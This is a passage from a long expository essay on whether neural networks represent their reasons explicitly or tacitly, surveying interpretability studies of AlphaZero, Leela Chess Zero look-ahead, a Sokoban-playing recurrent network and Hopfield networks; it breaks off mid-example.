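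AlphaZero's use of averages also makes the reasons for its choice somewhat harder to identify. Traditional chess programs use minimax, which assumes that each side always picks its best move, so the value of B is the value of one position at the end of one line. In the example, that value would be −0.35 and the early estimate of 0.30 would have no effect, whereas it counts for a third of AlphaZero's average. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging is better because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. But averaging also means that AlphaZero's estimate for a move can depend a little on every position it looked at.

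How much this matters depends on the position. If one reply refutes B, finding that reply takes about as many steps as there are moves in the line, even in a tree with millions of positions, so on Kirsh's account the reason is fairly explicit. The reason for move A is harder to find, because its four positions are all mildly favourable and none of them shows what is good about the move. If a real search preferred a quiet move because thousands of continuations turned out slightly better on average, the only exact explanation would be the whole set of continuations. That seems to be what Smith meant by the level of the entire system. Nobody could follow an explanation that long, and if a shorter one exists, it isn't written in the tree.

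The tree also doesn't contain the reasons for the values at its tips. It records a value of −0.40 for the position after R, but the network produced that number in a single forward pass, so anyone who wants to know why must look at the network's activations.

Smith offered AlphaZero as a particularly clear proof that tacit computation exists, but said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. AlphaZero shows that a system can record a choice in one place while many of the reasons for it remain spread across millions of evaluations. Whether language models record the reasons for their decisions is a separate empirical question.

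### Concepts in the network

The search also trains the network. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights so that the value approaches the game's result and the policy approaches each move's share of the search's visits. In the example, the policy started at 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and the training target is 4/7 and 3/7, or about 0.57 and 0.43. The target contains nothing about R. After many such examples, the network should favour moves like A without searching. To do this in positions it has never seen, it needs some property that those positions share. So a reason that was scattered over many searches could end up as a state in the network.

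In the first large study of AlphaZero's chess concepts, McGrath and colleagues (2022) examined only the network, without the search. They trained linear probes to predict concepts that people had already defined, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how safe the king is. They took some of these concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more themselves. For a typical concept, they trained the probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. Many of the concepts were easier to predict from the middle layers than from the raw input, although AlphaZero had not been trained on human games. Information about the concepts generally appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

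McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that the probes do not establish that AlphaZero prefers a move because it makes the king safer. Some of the largest probe errors were in predicting Stockfish's overall score of a position. In twelve of these cases, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score is based on the pieces as they stand, while the network's activations apparently already reflected the coming capture, which hints at some look-ahead without any tree search.

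Starting from human concepts limits what a probe can find. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They reported that its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. If the later layers represent the reasons for the network's moves, probing for the usual chess concepts may not be the best way to find them.

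### Learning from rejected lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used the search to find concepts that nobody had named in advance. They distinguish the "mathematical reason" for AlphaZero's choice of a line, which is that it maximises the estimated value at each move, from the many conceptual explanations that might fit the same choice. The averages in the tree record the mathematical reason, but Schut and colleagues were looking for the conceptual explanations.

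Their method compares the line AlphaZero chose with lines it examined and rejected. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ those at the same step of a rejected one. They look for a direction $v$ with few non-zero entries such that $v \cdot z_t^{+}$ is higher than $v \cdot z_t^{-}$ at every step. Such a direction might represent something the chosen plan brings about, such as more active pieces. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have had no real basis. They also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, so that fewer directions fit by chance.

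Many directions remain after this step, so two filters narrow them down. One keeps a concept only if another AI system that lacks it improves at the relevant positions after training on examples of it. The other keeps concepts that carry information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

In one of the resulting examples, most players would continue the attack on the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying.

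In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) then tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters, using 36 to 48 puzzles for each player. The players first looked for the best moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried further puzzles. They agreed with AlphaZero more often after the teaching, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

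This evidence is encouraging but limited. If the three phases were equally long, each score rests on 12 to 16 puzzles, so one puzzle changes it by six to eight percentage points. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to puzzles in which the natural move is wrong. Participants could also learn from the examples without learning the direction used to select them.

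Still, if the improvement is real, the grandmasters learned something from a few positions that they could apply to new ones without AlphaZero's search, so at least some of what the search finds can be condensed. It is less clear whether AlphaZero had already condensed it. An activation direction that separates chosen lines from rejected ones may only correlate with whatever made the network value the chosen lines. Changing the activations along that direction would test this.

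## Look-ahead inside chess networks that run no search

An engine like AlphaZero can also play without search, by choosing the move to which its network assigns the highest probability. A bot that used only the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's design, reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best human players. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, describes a network of about the same strength that learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

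A single forward pass cannot search a tree of millions of positions, but Leela's 15-layer network might use some of its layers to work out a few future moves. It might instead recognise patterns in the current position that usually go with good moves, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once. Both methods could produce the same move, so telling them apart requires examining the network's activations. If the network does work out future moves, a further question is whether any activations represent them.

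### Choosing puzzles that need calculation

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for information about future moves inside a version of Leela's network with 109 million weights. The network is a transformer, like a language model, and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, attention heads copy information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight, which sets how much of the information on one square it adds to the other. A feed-forward part then processes each square separately. At the end, the network scores each move using the activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would also keep information about future moves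 on the squares those moves involve.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line at least three moves long. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They removed every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves more than a 10% probability, because simple patterns might be enough to solve it. To ensure that the line was nearly forced, they also required a probability of at least 50% from Leela for each of the player's moves and from the small network for the opponent's reply. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

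In one position, White moves a knight to the square g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows.

The selection makes any look-ahead easier to find, but it also limits the results to hard, mostly forced positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects Jenner and colleagues found were much weaker in the remaining 17% of selected puzzles.

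### Future moves in the activations

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted version by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made the winning move bad according to Leela but hardly affected the small network's output. Then they patched in the corrupted version's activations, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell.

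Patching the target square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which exclude the corrupted square and the target of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. So partway through the forward pass, the choice of the knight move to g6 depends on something the network has stored on h4. Patching does not identify what is stored, which could be that the rook will move there or just that Black cannot defend the square.

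A second set of experiments traced where this information goes. Of the network's 360 attention heads, one in layer 12 had by far the largest effect when patched. It often carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first, the direction needed for the third move's consequences to affect the first move. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and the weight linking these two squares was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting that weight alone to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Most puzzles did not depend this heavily on one weight, so the network probably has other routes for the information.

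Jenner and colleagues also found 78 attention heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, they blocked information from leaving that move's target square through the heads for the piece that would be there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This seems to be independent evidence that the network computes what a piece could do from its future square, rather than only marking the square as important.

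The third experiment was a probe that predicts where the player's next piece will land. Given the first move's target square $t$, it computes a score for every square $y$,

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_t) + c,$$

where $h_y$ and $h_t$ are the activations on the two squares and training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was the third move's target in 92% of the puzzles kept back for testing. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random weights, so it was not doing all the work itself. The 92% is for the landing square, and a second probe predicts which square the piece comes from. It also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and whose best line is nearly forced, where there is a definite future move to find.

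The experiments make a good case that Leela explicitly represents some future moves. The probe finds the third move in the activations, and the patching and the attention heads show that later steps use activations on the same squares. Jenner and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would be to write a different third move into the activations and see whether the first move changed to suit it. The network may also store a threat, such as "a rook on h4 would give mate if the pawn left", without marking it as the third move. That would still be look-ahead, because the network would be using information about a future move to choose the present one.

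### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and added 2,200 puzzles whose best line is seven moves long. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. The effect was strong when the fourth move, played by the opponent, captured on the square where the third move had landed, and almost absent when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth.

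For the seventh move, the patching effects were small and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the fifth move is much stronger.

The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the fifth move's square. Cruz found that it responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. The head could be applying a general procedure for linking moves or recognising a common shape. Cruz says the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or matching patterns. In either case, the network may represent the future moves explicitly without representing the rule that links them.

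Cruz also studied positions with two plausible first moves, A and B. Leela had to give each move a probability of at least 30%, and then give at least 70% to the expected reply and to the player's next move in each line. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met these and the other conditions. Patching the target square of B's first move made A more likely, and patching the target square of B's third move often did too, so the network had processed more than one line. The layer-12 head mostly handled the two lines separately, although in a few hand-made positions with two different checkmates it also carried information between them.

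It is tempting to conclude that the network compares A with B. But A's probability could rise just because of the way the network turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},$$

where $s_m$ is the score of move $m$. Suppose A and B are the only moves and both score 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73%, although A's own score is still 2. A network that scored the two lines in complete isolation would therefore give the result that Cruz found. Log odds have the same problem, since they also depend on the scores of all the other moves.

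### When the network finds the move and plays another

A network can represent the right future move and still choose the wrong move now. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move probabilities that Leela would give if it stopped after each layer, by setting the contributions of all later attention and feed-forward parts to zero. In many puzzles, the correct move was the most probable at some middle layer but not at the end.

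They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same filters for difficulty and forced lines as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to find the rest of the line when given the correct first move. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles under the same filters.

Look-ahead seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe found it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they zeroed the single attention weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, the correct move was no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles.

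Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network ends up choosing a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. To test this, they took concepts from Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king, and calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change them:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)].$$

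Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, $c(s)$ is the concept's value in the current position, and $c(s_m)$ is its value after $m$. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then changed the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than recover answers the network had already found. It makes the network play more aggressively, which helps because many puzzles reward aggression.

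The experiment does not show that the network has a variable for safety that outweighs the future move. Sandmann and colleagues found the direction for their intervention by calculating which change in the activations would most affect the network's preference for safe moves. This calculation can produce a direction even if no activation stands for safety. They say they do not know how the network represents safety, and they do not describe the mechanism behind the preference. The preference could be tacit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

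Like AlphaZero's network, this one also gives each position a value, and these values offer another way to tell the two moves apart. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the correct move and the position after its own choice, it rated the first as better in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. But this took two further forward passes, and the researchers compared the results themselves.

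### Separate pathways for separate moves

These studies concentrate on particular squares, heads or concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the whole computation behind a move in a larger Leela network. They trained sparse replacements for the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. Each replacement has a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the input to its part of the network to approximate that part's output.

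Lin and colleagues report that every replacement captures over 60% of the variation in the original outputs. That could leave almost 40% uncaptured, so a trace may leave out something important.

To find the features behind a candidate move, the researchers removed features one at a time and kept those whose removal most changed the move's probability. They then linked these features into a kind of attribution graph they call a reasoning pathway.

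In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it is correctly active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, and features for the queen's attack on h7 weakened or disappeared. The change inserted the false information that a rook defends h7, and later steps in the network proceeded as if it were true. The feature is therefore a reason variable, at least in this position.

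Lin and colleagues had less success explaining why the network doesn't assign a higher probability to a checkmate in one move. Removing a feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised that probability to 90.6%, although the pawn plays no part in the checkmate. They suggest that the pawn makes the network overvalue its defensive position. But when they changed the intermediate features in this explanation, the probabilities moved by only two to four percentage points, so most of the jump remains unexplained.

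They also compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number shared by the total number of distinct features in the two sets. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for features picked at random. It was 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move and 8.39% when the two were close. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

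Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, and it fits Cruz's finding that one head handles two lines separately. The network could still compare the lines, since a comparison might need only a few of the shared features. Lin and colleagues did not test whether any of those features are used to compare them.

### Skill and depth

If look-ahead makes these networks strong, a stronger player might be expected to use more layers to calculate further. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied this in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. It takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the heads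 that mattered is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total effect of removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one at a time.

The main test used forks, moves that attack the enemy king and queen at once. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps from the lowest rating to the highest, in total by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The averages cover 238 to 368 positions per piece in which the fork was the network's top move at every rating.

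But the extra depth does not seem to come from calculating longer lines. Even blunders became deeper by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. In a separate set of puzzles, Litman found that the solution deepened more than the best other move by 0.15 layers for checkmates in one and 0.12 for checkmates in three, with overlapping error ranges. One of the heads that became more important for knight forks attends from a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could fork it. A head like this could detect a threat without following a line of play. The study covers one small network trained to imitate people, so stronger play in Leela may work differently.

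### Where the choice between moves happens

The strongest evidence of explicit representation is for particular chess facts, such as the landing squares of future moves and the squares a rook defends. No one has found a variable in these networks that represents one line being better than another, but none of the five studies ran a test designed to find one. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines. Cruz came closest, but showed only that damage to one line can make the other more likely. These studies are therefore not evidence that the variable does not exist.

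Leela may choose a move without first representing it as better than the others. It can score each move separately and leave the comparison to the final step, in which the engine picks the move with the highest probability. The scores themselves would still be explicit.

The forgotten puzzles fit this account fairly well. In 63.4% of them, the correct move is still ranked first just before the last feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately. This layer can lower the score of a sacrifice on g6 or raise that of a quiet move elsewhere, but it cannot directly compare two moves that involve different squares. The evidence is not conclusive, because an earlier attention head could have brought the necessary information together.

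One way to find out would be to repeat Cruz's experiment and record the scores themselves. If damage to B's future moves lowers $s_B$ but does not change $s_A$, the comparison happens only at the end. If $s_A$ also changes, the lines interact somewhere inside the network, and it would be worth looking for a variable that carries the interaction.

Lin and colleagues found a feature in the last layer of the larger Leela network that may be a decision variable. It marks the target square of the network's top move, and when active, it is on the right square 99.2% of the time. They do not report testing whether changing the feature changes the move, so it may record the decision or just reflect a high score for that square.

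## Plans inside a network that solves Sokoban

The chess studies located future moves in Leela's activations but did not explain how the network finds them. In a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have identified the activations that hold the plan and many of the weights that build it.

### The game and the network

Sokoban takes place on a grid of floor squares and walls. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins by getting every box onto a target square. Since the player can't pull, a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. Most levels in these studies have four boxes and an open area of eight by eight squares.

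Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board. To update a square, the network applies a small set of weights, called a kernel, to the three-by-three patch around it, and it uses the same kernel everywhere on the board. The network also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can keep working on an unfinished plan. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick.

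Training was model-free. Nobody gave the network the rules of Sokoban, trained it to predict the next position or built a search procedure into it. It played hundreds of thousands of levels, and training adjusted the weights to make rewarded moves more likely.

### Evidence from behaviour

Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, whatever went on inside it. They took what they called a behaviourist approach and looked for three abilities a planner should have: coping with new situations, learning from limited data, and performing better with more time to compute.

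The DRC did well on all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with a structure designed for planning solved between 56% and 84%. It had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

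None of this shows how the network does it. A large network with no memory between moves solved 96% of the same new levels, so a high score is weak evidence of planning. The benefit from standing still is stronger evidence, but a set of heuristics that needs time to pass information across the board might benefit too.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Either probe could also predict "never". The simplest probes used only the square's 32 activations in one layer, and they did far better than probes given the board itself. Across the whole board, the predicted pushes usually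 form routes from boxes to targets.

These routes change in the first few ticks. In one level, the network's initial plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to another box and target. A few ticks later, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced it. Routes appeared even when the researchers removed the player from the board, though on some boards they later vanished.

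To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could be pushed along a short or a long path. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short path, and its direction for the first step of the long path. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. The intervention worked for boxes in 56% to 81% of cases. Adding random directions of similar size worked about 30% of the time in most conditions.

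Those levels were simple and made for the purpose, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used hard levels from the standard collection in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. When they changed the planned direction on a box's square, the box went the new way in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push seems to have been one that would have trapped the box immediately. The success rate was 82.5% when success in any of the three other directions counted.

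The same study explained an odd habit. Early in a level, the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs some reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this "pacing" gives the network time to improve its plan, and several results support them:

- Plans were worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other levels. The probe's F1 score, which combines how many pushes it finds with how many of its predictions are right, was 51% compared with 68%.
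- Plans then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60.
- Making the player stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, it stood still more often, while the total time it spent on circles and standing still hardly changed.

Pacing may be tacit, since a probe for whether the player was currently pacing scored only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". The probe did not test whether the network represents something slightly different, such as the plan being unfinished, and paces whenever that is true.

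### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has channels that each stand for one direction. A high value on a square in a box-right channel means that the player will push a box right when one is there. They called these path channels and counted 20 for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine directions, out of 96 channels. Some mainly cover the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the network can plan two pushes from the same square in different directions at different times.

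Since each direction has its own channels, the researchers could look at the kernels between them and see how a path grows. Kernels that read the board first place values next to boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend these values into paths. If $R(x)$ is the value for "push right" on square $x$, counting squares from left to right, the main terms in its update are

$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = f\,R(x-1) + b\,R(x+1) + \dots$$

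with $f$ and $b$ positive. The first term extends a path forward from a box, because a box pushed right from $x-1$ lands on $x$ and can go on from there. The second extends a path backward from a target. Similar kernels let a path turn, for instance by passing a value from the right channel to the down channel. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight for as long as it can.

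Targets and obstacles send negative contributions that stop a path from growing past them. If a path does run into a wall, the wall square takes a negative value, and the kernels that extend paths carry this value back along the path and erase its last steps. On any one square, a high value for one direction lowers the values for the other three, so usually only the strongest remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all.

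### A path that meets a wall

In the level below, # is a wall, a dot is floor, @ is the player and t is the target. The box stands on square a, and squares b, c and e are empty floor.

```
#  .  .  #  #
@  a  b  c  #
#  #  e  #  #
#  #  t  #  #
```

The solution is to push the box right from a to b, walk round to the square above b, and push the box down twice. If the box went on to c, it would be stuck.

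The network's real values are messy, so this example uses invented numbers and simpler rules. The box keeps "right" at 2 on square a. At each tick, a path gives 2 to the next square straight ahead. On b, the only square where this path can turn, it also gives 1 to "down". When a path reaches a wall square, that square's value drops to −5 and stays there. Each square adds any negative value from the square ahead to its own value. If "right" and "down" both have a value on b, the higher one stays and the other becomes 0. The example leaves out the path that would grow backward from the target.

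| Tick | a, right | b, right | b, down | c, right | Wall beyond c | e, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −5 | 2 |

At tick 1, "right" has a value of 2 on b and "down" has a value of 1, so the path continues through c and hits the wall at tick 3. At tick 4, c receives 2 from b and −5 from the wall, for a total of −3. At tick 5, "right" on b receives 2 from a and −3 from c, for a total of −1. This is lower than the 1 for "down", so the path turns down. The new path reaches e at tick 6, and a push down from there puts the box on the target. The plan is now right from a, down from b and down from e.

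Taufeeque and colleagues describe a case on a 20 by 20 board in which the planned path grew backward from the target. It ran straight past a side route, met a wall, turned and met another wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction, and the path continued along the side route until it joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the original path stayed, and the network ended up with a plan that went through the wall.

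They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a path had faded quickly next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive kept the path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, including the competition between directions. That is plausible, but they did not check it by separating out those cases.

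Other tests support the labels on the channels. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 random path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the share by 41.3%. Changing the values in the box channels changed the player's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with the earlier probe. The difference was larger for the player's path, at 53.2% compared with 20.7%. So for boxes, reading the channels directly makes the plan simpler to find but not clearly easier to control.

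### What is explicit and what is tacit

The network represents its planned pushes explicitly. The activations that encode them are decision variables. Each one stands for a push in a certain direction from a certain square, and later steps use it that way to extend the path and to choose the player's next move.

The strength of those activations is harder to classify. It determines which of two paths the network keeps, and obstacles lower it while targets raise it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare it to a value function, which estimates how good an action is. But it does not measure everything that training rewarded. Each step reduces the reward, so shorter paths are better, and the network usually chooses them. Yet in one level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, the researchers wrote all but the last two squares of each route into the starting activations, and the network completed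 both and kept the longer one. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it kept the shorter one.

Path length itself therefore doesn't seem to affect the competition. Short paths normally win because they take fewer ticks to complete. The network's tendency to choose them looks tacit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early.

The negative value on a wall square is close to a reason variable. It stands for something like "a box cannot go this way", and it changes the plan by cutting off the path. At tick 6 in the example, the −5 on c still marks a push to the right as bad. But no number in the table represents the fact that the network chose "down" on b because the other route was blocked.

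The transition rule, which specifies where a push moves a box, is tacit. The weight $f$ connects each square to the one on its right because a push to the right moves a box by one square, but the network executes this rule without representing it in any activation. The pruning rule, that a path leading into a wall should lose its last steps, is also tacit. The same kernels apply on every square, so each rule has the sort of common mechanism that Davies required for tacit knowledge and is more than a description that happens to fit.

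It is less clear whether all this amounts to search. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this. They had found neither a value for each plan nor several plans at the same time. The 2025 study found two routes for one box represented at the same time, with the stronger suppressing the weaker. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. This competition is much closer to search, although the network compares activations on one square rather than scores for whole plans.

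### Why this search is readable

The Sokoban network's transition and pruning rules are tacit, but researchers worked them out by reading the weights. Search learned by a network can therefore be readable even though the network has no tree to inspect, contrary to what Smith's AlphaZero example might suggest.

The researchers also used what they had learned to help the network on large boards, where paths faded before they connected. They first had to replace its output stage, which only fits the original board size. The network could then solve a zig-zag level of up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the stored activations by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. This was only a partial repair, because stronger multiplication sometimes made the activations chaotic.

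The plans are probably readable largely because of the design of the network and the game. Each square of the board has its own activations, and a push moves a box by one square, a distance that a three-by-three kernel easily covers. A map of pushes is an obvious way to store a plan in such a network. A language model has no board built into its activations, and the consequences of a sentence have no comparable spatial layout. The Sokoban network is also very small, with about 1.29 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied.

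Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more copies of the network that they trained separately, so the result isn't an accident of one training run. The plan doesn't depend on memory between moves either. In 2024, they trained a probe on a Sokoban network that starts afresh at every move, and the probe predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. But that network also uses kernels on a grid, so this result gives little evidence about other designs.

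Even here the explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but nobody has found what makes it switch. Moving the player by one square can also change which plan the network chooses, even when the difference would not matter to someone good at the game. Something else must affect the choice between plans. It could be an unidentified variable or a side effect of how the paths grow.

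## Optimisation with no stored objective

Path length does not seem to affect which route the Sokoban network keeps, although someone watching it play might say that it minimises the number of steps. It is hard to establish what the mechanism in such a complicated network minimises, if anything. Some simpler systems provably lower a particular quantity, even though no part of them computes it.

### A memory that lowers its energy

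*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that recovers a whole memory from part of it. Hopfield's example was a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier, which a good system of this kind should retrieve from just "& Wannier, (1941)".

The network has no layers. Every unit connects to every other, and each has a state $s_i$ of 1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but the version with −1 is easier to follow.) The units update one at a time, in random order. To update, unit $i$ adds up what it receives from the others,

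$$h_i = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, s_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$. It takes the state 1 if $h_i$ is positive and −1 if $h_i$ is negative, and keeps its state if $h_i$ is zero. The network runs until no unit changes, and the final pattern of states is the memory it has recalled.

To store a pattern $p$, Hopfield adds $p_i p_j$ to each weight $w_{ij}$. Two units that agree in the pattern then push each other towards the same state, and two that differ push each other towards opposite states.

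Hopfield showed why the network settles by defining a quantity he called the energy, by analogy with magnets:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

Suppose the weights are symmetric, so that $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$. The terms of $E$ that involve unit $i$ then add up to $-s_i h_i$. If the unit flips, they become $+s_i h_i$, where $s_i$ is still the old state, so the energy changes by $2 s_i h_i$. But the unit flips only when its old state and $h_i$ have opposite signs. Each flip therefore lowers the energy by $2|h_i|$, so the network can never return to an earlier pattern of states. Since there are finitely many patterns, the flips must eventually stop.

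Take three units and the stored pattern (1, 1, −1). The weights are $w_{12} = 1$ and $w_{13} = w_{23} = -1$. If the network starts from (1, −1, −1), where the second unit is wrong, the energy is

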